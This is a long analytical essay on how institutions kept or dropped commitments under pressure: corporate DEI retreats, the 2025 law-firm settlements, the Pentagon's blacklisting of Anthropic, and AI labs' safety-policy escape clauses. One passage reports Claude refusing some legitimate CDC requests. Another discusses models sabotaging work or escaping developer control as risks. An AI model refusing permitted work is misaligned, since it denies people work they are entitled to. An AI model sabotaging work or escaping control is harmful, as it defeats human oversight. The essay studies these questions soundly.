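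Charitable foundations changed their language too, although they have no shoppers or shareholders to please. *The Retreat from DEI* tracked 67 diversity terms across 3,612 archived web pages from thirteen large American foundations. Among the nine with data for both years, median use fell by about 40% between 2023 and 2025. With so few foundations, the evidence is only suggestive. If use had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

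One Conference Board finding offers weak evidence of a hidden commitment to diversity. HR Dive (2025) reported that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing board committee oversight of diversity rose from 72% to 79%, and read this as a sign that companies were moving the work inside. But the number of companies rose only from 56 to 60, as fifteen reported such oversight for the first time and eleven stopped, so the percentages must describe a much smaller group than the full 500.

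### What they kept

The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ rights group, has graded companies' workplace policies since 2002. Ford, Harley-Davidson and Lowe's stopped taking part in 2024. The number of Fortune 500 participants fell from 377 to 131 in the 2026 edition, according to Hotspots Magazine (2026), but the group found no decline in any of the policies it measures. Parisi (2026) reported that 108 of the large companies that took part still earned a perfect score.

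The campaign wants these policies to survive, and companies that stopped answering may have changed more than those that continued. But a critic of the index agrees that some of the policies outlasted the exits. 1792 Exchange, a group that opposes corporate activism and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the figure, told Fox News that 72% of Fortune 500 companies still offered health benefits covering transgender care.

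Estimates of how many companies kept their programmes differ wildly, mostly because they count different things:

- In early 2025, Yoshino and Glasgow, in *Corporate America isn't abandoning DEI*, cited a count by the conservative Heritage Foundation that 486 of the Fortune 500 still had inclusion statements or commitments on their websites.
- Hill (2026), in *DEI Isn't Dead*, reports research in which 80% of American organisations remained committed to inclusion.
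- In a survey of 420 corporate impact staff, 78% said their organisations had continued their "purpose" work as before, but only 57% did at large companies. Meanwhile, 69% had changed how they described it in public, according to Curran (2026), in *Corporate America's anti-woke retreat is reaching its limits*.
- Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that 395 of the S&P 500 had some kind of diversity programme in 2024 and 215 had one with real rules and procedures. Only 54 kept their programmes after Trump's order, The Emancipator (2026) reported.

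Keeping a statement on a website takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of continuity. "Purpose" work includes donations and volunteering, and Benevity, the company behind that survey, sells software for managing them. The Berkeley figure casts the most doubt on the view that little changed, since 54 is only a quarter of the number that had formal programmes. Continuity is therefore well supported for particular benefits and policies, but much less so for whole programmes. Fairfax and Martinez state that 97% of the Fortune 500 were still promoting their programmes at the end of 2025, but the count they cite dates from December 2024, before the main wave of exits.

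### Released from a pretence, or starting one

Some people in business did say they had been pretending. In the Financial Times' *Is corporate America going Maga?* (2025), which Today in the Markets reposted, bankers described censoring themselves to avoid offending younger colleagues, women and minorities. One who said "I feel liberated" spoke anonymously, so he was not trying to impress the new government. But he was glad he could use offensive words at work, which is little evidence of whether his bank had wanted its hiring goals.

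Opponents of the programmes make a similar claim about whole companies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* (2026) argues that support for the Human Rights Campaign's index was "never organic" and that companies took part to avoid public shaming and pressure from activist investors. This is almost exactly Kuran's theory, though the Heritage Foundation had campaigned for the retreat it describes. If this were true of most companies, they should have dropped the policies as soon as they stopped answering the survey, but the policies that the index measures seem largely to have survived.

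Yoshino and Glasgow, who run a centre on diversity at New York University, argue that a company can announce a retreat to satisfy activists and then reassure its employees that little has changed. Ford still promised an inclusive workplace in its announcement, and Walmart still spoke of "belonging". Goldman Sachs dropped a rule on the diversity of boards at companies it invests in, but told the Wall Street Journal that it still believed in diverse boards (*DEI Rules That Changed Corporate Boards Are Vanishing*). In their view, social pressure reversed direction, and companies that had overstated their enthusiasm began to understate it.

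Both accounts can be true of different companies, or of different people in the same company. But a company may keep a policy it has renounced without secretly believing in it. The policy may be popular with staff, or nobody may have got round to ending it. Sterling and Dudley note that doing nothing is often cheaper than doing something. Larcker and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the earlier talk had little connection to practice. If so, companies that deleted it had few practices to undo. Quietly keeping a policy is better evidence of conviction when doing so is risky, for example when a government contractor keeps a mentoring scheme that officials have called discriminatory.

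### The case for legal risk

The strongest rival explanation is the sudden change that Fairfax and Martinez describe in what companies stood to lose, which could explain the retreat without assuming hidden preferences. After January 2025, a public commitment could attract an investigation, while companies that retreated quietly could expect at least some protection. The Justice Department threatened to use the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false statements to obtain government money. A contractor that certified its compliance with discrimination law while running a programme the department considered illegal could be liable, and an employee who reported it could collect a share of the penalty.

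The legal threat to these programmes was real. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay more than $17 million, without admitting liability, over practices such as tying executives' bonuses to demographic targets. The settlement covered conduct going back to 2019.

Legal risk explains the pattern of deletions better than a general dislike of diversity. Delikat and colleagues found that companies cut references to hiring goals and diverse interview lists, which officials had attacked, but mentioned equal pay about as often as before. Legal risk also explains why companies might change the label first, since investigators and activists can search a filing more easily than they can observe a promotion meeting. Many of the companies that left the Human Rights Campaign's survey held federal contracts, as we would expect if they were responding to a common shock.

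Legal pressure does not fully explain the retreat. Trump's orders came too late to cause the exits of 2024, although companies may have anticipated them after the election, and the Supreme Court's ruling did not bind employers. In 2025, 94% of financial companies still mentioned diversity in their annual reports, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to 60%, close to that of the rest of the market. Legal pressure may have spread to these companies, or they may have followed what others were doing.

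Fairfax and Martinez also argue that boards misjudged the legal risk, because abandoning a programme can itself lead to lawsuits from employees who suffer discrimination or investors who relied on the company's promises. Federal orders targeted only "illegal" programmes without making clear which programmes those were, and sixteen state attorneys general issued guidance on how to run lawful ones. If boards changed course without weighing this, legal calculation doesn't fully explain their decision, and the obvious other explanations are copying other companies and fear of standing out.

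### The holdouts, and signs of a limit

Costco faced the same federal law as Walmart but kept its programme. Its board unanimously opposed a shareholder proposal to investigate the programme's risks, arguing that the programme was lawful and helped the company attract and retain staff. Shareholders rejected the proposal in January 2025. Apple shareholders cast 97% of votes against a proposal to abolish the company's diversity efforts. Deere shareholders cast more than 98% against such a proposal, even though the company had already announced a retreat.

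Target, by contrast, suffered boycotts and a large fall in market value after its reversal. A single company's shares can fall for many reasons, so the Berkeley study is more informative. Jacob Grumbach and his co-author compared companies' share returns with those expected for firms of the same size and industry, according to HR Dive. Companies that kept their programmes, including Costco, Apple and Delta, did no worse than those that backed away, such as Target, Walmart and IBM, HR Brew reports. Grumbach concludes that large corporations backed down "for no financial gain", as quoted by ESG Dive. That may go too far, because companies chose whether to stay, and those with the most to fear from the federal government may have avoided a loss by leaving. Equal returns would then mean that each group had judged its own position correctly.

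Curran, a lawyer who advises companies on diversity programmes, argued in August 2026 that the retreat was nearing its limit. He pointed out that the 22 proposals against these programmes voted on by May had won about 1% support on average. But such proposals had won under 2% the year before, at the height of the retreat, so shareholders had never been driving it. Benevity's survey and the Berkeley results are newer and more relevant evidence.

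Government pressure had not eased. In February 2026 the head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law wrote to the 500 largest companies, warning that programmes renamed "belonging" or "opportunity" might be just as unlawful. A further order in March extended the certification rules to subcontractors. In *The Next Era of DEI*, Henderson (2026) expects the Congress elected in November to bring more oversight but no new law. Companies may have dismantled as much as they are willing to, but they have little reason yet to resume talking publicly about diversity.

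### What a deleted word reveals

Orrick's figures allow a rough calculation of how much a company's language reveals about its beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of companies sincerely support diversity programmes, half don't, and none changed its position between 2024 and 2026. Suppose also that 95% of supporters and 85% of sceptics used the term "DEI" in 2024, which gives the observed average of 90%, and that 14% of supporters and 2% of sceptics used it in 2026, which gives an average of 8%.

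| | Chance that a company is a supporter if it uses the term | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53% | 25% |
| 2026 | 88% | 47% |

Nearly every company used the term in 2024, so using it was almost no evidence of support, and by 2026 leaving it out was almost no evidence of opposition. The informative companies in both years were the few that went against the prevailing pressure, as Costco did. The filings could therefore have reversed without any change in companies' beliefs.

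The same caution applies to the safety pledges that AI companies signed when governments were asking for them.

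## When a government singles out one company: law firms in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

American officials pressured many banks and employers at once, but when a government punishes a single company, that company's rivals can gain from it. They can support the company, stay silent, or take its customers. Large American law firms faced this choice in March 2025, and AI labs faced it a year later, when the Defense Department acted against Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its models.

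### Nine settlements and four lawsuits

President Trump's orders named law firms that had represented his opponents, employed people who had investigated him, or taken up causes he disliked. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which backed the firms in court, writes that the firms' lawyers were to lose their security clearances, access to federal buildings, and any chance of government contracts or jobs. Government contractors also had to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. A firm could therefore lose clients with government contracts even if it did no government work itself.

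| Date in 2025 | Orders and lawsuits | Settlements, with the free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Order against Perkins Coie | |
| 12 March | Judge blocks most of it, a day after the firm sues | |
| 14 March | Order against Paul Weiss | |
| 20 March | | Paul Weiss, $40 million |
| 25–27 March | Orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale | |
| 28 March | Both sue, and judges block most of each order the same day | Skadden, $100 million |
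| 1–2 April | | Willkie Farr & Gallagher and Milbank, $100 million each |
| 9 April | Order against Susman Godfrey | |
| 11 April | Susman Godfrey sues | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman, $125 million each; Cadwalader, $100 million |
| 15 April | Judge blocks most of the Susman Godfrey order | |

The promises add up to $940 million. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* reports that the nine firms also agreed to change or scrap diversity programmes and to hire lawyers from across the political spectrum. It describes all nine as targets of orders, but only Paul Weiss had received one before settling.

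The sequence looks like a threshold cascade, with one settlement, then three within a week, then five in a day. The price rose from $40 million to as much as $125 million, so a lower price doesn't explain why later firms settled. Settling may have become less damaging to a firm's reputation as more firms did it.

But all these firms feared the same president, and a common threat could have produced the same list. It helps a little to compare the twenty large firms that received letters about their diversity programmes in mid-March from the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Six later settled, two sued after receiving orders, and twelve did neither. Firms under similar pressure evidently made different choices, though a letter was a much milder threat than an order.

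### Why a court order did not reassure Paul Weiss

Paul Weiss settled eight days after a judge had blocked most of the order against Perkins Coie. Three firms had won such rulings by the time the last five firms settled, so the firms that gave in knew that courts were willing to block these orders.

Brad Karp, then Paul Weiss's chairman, gave his reasons in an email to the firm on 23 March. He wrote that Paul Weiss had prepared to sue, but that winning would not have changed its clients' belief that the administration saw the firm as an enemy. He had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but he said some had instead approached its clients and tried to recruit its lawyers.

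Karp had a reason to share the blame, but his account fits the way the business works. A client can quickly move a merger to another firm, and a partner who leaves often takes clients along. The firms that settled also tended to earn a lot from mergers and other deals, many of which need a regulator's approval. Susman Godfrey and Jenner & Block are best known for courtroom work, and a client who needs a litigator might not mind one who fights the government. WilmerHale fits this explanation less well because it has a large practice advising companies on regulation.

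Some rivals helped the targeted firms rather than taking advantage of them. Williams & Connolly represented Perkins Coie, and Cooley represented Jenner & Block. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, although none of the ten largest by revenue did.

Some clients later punished the firms that had settled. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that at least eleven large companies were taking work away from them or planning to give more work to the firms that had resisted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cut ties with Skadden and Latham. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm.

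The settlements may still have been good business. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites the legal commentator David Lat, who thinks things have not gone badly for the firms that settled. Masnick despises the settlements, but he accepts that they had some of the effect Trump wanted, since the largest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. He also finds it unclear whether the firms have done much of the free work they promised for the president's causes. If they haven't, the settlements are themselves a case of decoupling, because the firms did not keep a promise the government had demanded.

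### Four victories and an appeal

All four firms that sued won in the district courts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Four judges struck down the orders as unconstitutional in May and June 2025.

The Justice Department appealed, but on 2 March 2026 it asked to withdraw its appeals. A WilmerHale spokesperson called this "clearly the right" decision in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The department reversed that decision almost immediately and filed its *Brief for Appellants* (2026) by the end of the week.

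Three appeal judges heard the case on 14 May. James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group said afterwards that the government's best hopes were a dissent from Neomi Rao, the panel's only Trump appointee, or a ruling that revived only the part of the orders removing security clearances. He thought even Rao was unlikely to dissent, according to *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* in Bloomberg Government, which expected a ruling within weeks.

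Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reported that WilmerHale and Jenner & Block used Paul Weiss's settlement in their arguments. The settlement helps their case because Trump withdrew the order against Paul Weiss once the firm had promised free legal work and policy changes, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear about its lawyers' access to secrets.

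### The labs loosen their limits on military work

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although the licence barred military use by others. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage.

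The 2024 election can't explain OpenAI's change, which came ten months earlier, and it doesn't easily explain Meta's, which came the day before the vote. Google made its change last, when its main competitors were already selling to the military. It may have been following them, but it said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Growing military demand would also explain all three decisions, even if no company copied another.

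American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the agreed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The company's rules for defence customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. After an 18-month review, the Defense Department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar awards, so the department had other suppliers before the dispute began.

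### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a clause making Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

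The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December 2025 to early March 2026. The events that ended the talks took little more than a week:

1. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.
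2. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.
3. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.
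4. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
5. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

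As with the law firms, much of the pressure came through other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue for 2026.

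Anthropic resisted government pressure in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause development, so a company can give up one commitment and keep another despite serious consequences.

### OpenAI takes the contract

Hours after the government's announcements, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks. It said its deal ruled out using the models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. It also said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep its safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances.

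The contract nevertheless allowed use for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had rejected. The contract's published wording barred AI from independently controlling weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied even where the law set none.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI hastily amended the agreement to add limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met fierce opposition inside and outside the company. Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore influenced what OpenAI agreed to, through pressure from employees and the public.

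Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. The company also said Anthropic did not deserve the designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab. None of this required OpenAI to hide a preference. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab can sincerely want everyone to refuse and still gain by accepting when a rival has refused. A cynic would add that OpenAI risked little by expressing sympathy for Anthropic once it had the contract.

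Amodei took the cynical view in a note to employees that leaked a few days later, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and suggesting that Anthropic was suffering for not praising Trump. He then apologised for it. The note is a rare example of what a lab leader says when he expects only his staff to read it, and on the two disputed uses it matched his public statements.

### Support from employees and trade groups

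Employees at rival labs were bolder than the labs. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter published before the deadline, workers at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the department was playing the companies off against one another, and that this would work only while none of them knew where the others stood. An open letter is a sensible remedy for this lack of common knowledge, but executives could learn from this one only what their employees would support, not what other executives would do.

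After the designation, 38 people working on AI at major companies filed a brief in the California case. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities, filed another in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. Companies can oppose an official's decision through an association without any one of them attracting his attention, so this support was probably easier to give.

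The associations had their own interests at stake. In a passage Lin quotes, they described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships among their members, some of whom had built Claude into products they sold to the government. They also feared that officials might do the same to them. They repeated their support in a brief that April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

### The case for leaving lawful military uses to elected officials

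The government's central argument is that accountable officials should decide which uses are allowed. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that forbids a lawful use is replacing those officials' judgement with its own, and a supplier with different politics could do the same to a different government.

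Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that commanders cannot plan around a tool if its maker keeps control over how they may lawfully use it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, an officer might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the department also considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses.

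A milder failure had already occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But the episode shows that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

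Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government. Its remaining limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government did not dispute this, and it conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

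Anthropic's argument about surveillance has a weakness, though. If the law has failed to keep up with AI, the usual remedy is for Congress to change it. A company can reasonably decline to sell in the meantime, but its refusal protects nobody if a competitor sells instead.

The argument about elected officials is a strong reason for the department to choose its own suppliers, but a much weaker reason to punish one. Thayer himself writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the department could simply not buy a model that didn't suit it. The remaining questions were whether Anthropic's refusal made it a danger to the military's systems, and whether officials had really acted for that reason.

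### Two laws, two courts and opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that officials had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a threat. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

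The judge struck down that designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she did not require the department to buy from Anthropic. The designation under the other law was still before the appeals court in Washington, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 8 April, that court had already refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected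 the claim of retaliation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

By early October the Defense Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The company has won back access to most customers, including civilian agencies and contractors' private business, but not to the Defense Department's own contracts.

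### What keeps a holdout going

Both cases suggest that a company can afford to refuse a government if a neutral body can undo the penalty, or if rivals cannot or will not replace it. A simple formula shows how the two conditions work together. Let L be the monthly income that the penalty threatens, and r the share of it that rivals can take. A court lifts the penalty after T months with probability p, and otherwise the penalty lasts D months. The expected loss is then

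r × L × [pT + (1 − p)D].

In this invented example, the penalty threatens $10 million a month and lasts two years if no court lifts it.

| Company's position | r | p | T | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace, quick and reliable court | 1 | 0.9 | 1 month | $33 million |
| Easy to replace, slow and uncertain court | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | $150 million |
| Hard to replace, slow and uncertain court | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 months | $30 million |

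Being very hard for rivals to replace protects a company about as much as a good court does. The formula leaves out customers who never return, which was Karp's main worry. Perkins Coie got its first ruling within a day of suing, but nine firms still decided litigation was too dangerous.

Anthropic waited 17 days from filing suit for its first ruling, and got no relief under the second law. But it was harder to replace than a law firm. The military was using Claude in its operations in Iran, and a Pentagon official said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks, while the government was still defending the blacklist in court, Amodei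 was discussing the model with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

Being hard to replace can protect a company, but it also gives a government a reason to compel the company instead of excluding it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if the department needed Claude. The protection also fades, as the department had replaced Claude within about seven months. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the government was still insisting on the designation well after the talks about Mythos.

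Rivals could have protected Anthropic for longer by refusing the same two uses. A refusal by OpenAI alone would not have been enough, because Google and xAI were also supplying models for the department's general AI platform by early 2026, and the department could have asked them to take the classified contract instead. OpenAI could have expected its refusal to make a difference only if it had good reason to believe that both would refuse too.

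## Escape clauses: how the labs' promises to pause were withdrawn

Just as OpenAI could not count on its rivals to refuse the military contract, a lab that pauses development to make its models safer cannot count on its rivals to pause too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI responded to this problem by adding escape clauses to their safety frameworks, which allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival does not maintain equivalent ones. Anthropic later went further and dropped its promise to pause.

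### From rogue states to any rival

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed in bold type to pause developing more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Even then, the company would consult governments before loosening its rules. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a "race to the bottom".

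METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Holden Karnofsky, had suggested a wider exception in 2023. Karnofsky quotes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could continue if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

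Anthropic adopted a similar escape clause in October 2024, in a footnote to the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be a "clearly bad actor", and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The main text still required Anthropic to pause training any model as capable as one it could not yet secure.

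Two rivals made similar changes within six months, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made any pause of its own conditional on adoption across the industry. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival released high-risk AI without comparable safeguards. The article is unreliable in places. It calls Anthropic "the last lab standing", although Anthropic's broad clause came before the other two, and it wrongly claims that Meta had no safety framework.

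Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe can work like an escape clause, because a model no longer meets it once a rival releases an equally dangerous one.

Anthropic also removed some requirements shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), before training any model that needed the third. It dropped that rule in March 2025 and activated the third tier, ASL-3, in May. That same month, it narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but the timing gave critics a reason to doubt the rest of the policy.

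### The least careful lab sets the level

A lab with an escape clause has published its threshold. Suppose three labs have equally capable models and, if they ignored each other, would choose safeguards of 9, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose also that when a rival triggers a lab's clause, the lab may relax its safeguards to that rival's level.

| Lab | Level it would choose alone | Level allowed if any one rival is laxer | Level allowed only if every rival is laxer |
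|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If one laxer rival is enough, C sets the level for everyone. With any number of labs, the level that the clauses allow is the lowest that any of them would choose:

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

A clause that applied only when every rival was laxer would protect much more. A could drop to 6, but it would then match B, and neither could go lower.

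One other lab is enough to trigger the first kind of clause. In an industry of n labs, that is 1/(n − 1) of the others, or 50% with three labs and 20% with six, so the promise becomes more fragile as more companies reach the frontier. C's market share doesn't matter, and C need not have promised anything, so a small company with a dangerous enough model could release all the others from their pledges.

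Anthropic's actual clause was narrower than this in one respect, because a careless lab with weak models would not have triggered it. Anthropic also wrote only that it "might" lower its safeguards. But it would have judged for itself whether a rival's measures were equivalent, and labs publish very little about how they protect their model weights.

The claim that one more careless lab adds little risk is also truer of some dangers than others. A terrorist who can already get help from C's model gains little from A's. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each careless lab adds a separate chance of disaster. If each unsafe model has an independent 2% chance of causing one, a second model nearly doubles the total risk, from 2% to 3.96%.

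### What Anthropic promised in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
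|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
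| Sabotage work in which people rely on it heavily | Publish its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and get an outside review | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model itself |

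Anthropic has partly replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports cover public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.

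If Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a model could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

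Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, both limited to models that could speed up research this much:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

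It will also try to match a single rival's better safeguard if this would be no more of a burden than it was for the rival, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if other labs were laxer. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. In the three-lab example, labs that all began at 9 under the old kind of clause would have no grounds to relax until one of them dropped below 9. If they all began at 3 under the new kind, none would have to improve until the others had. As in Granovetter's crowds, the same group can settle at either level, depending largely on where it starts.

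The new policy also goes further than the escape clause it replaced, which applied only if a rival had reached a dangerous capability or was about to. Anthropic never used that clause, and it concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. By July, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither conditional promise applied. This is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

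The July version also clarified what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Both promises to delay depend on this definition. If AI tools greatly speed up the work but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant, Anthropic will not treat that as an acceleration. Anthropic covers its legal duties, including those under California law, in a separate document.

### The case for dropping the promise

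Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for these policies. He wanted them to make labs work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers tested rules to copy, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required one lab to stop while the others continued.

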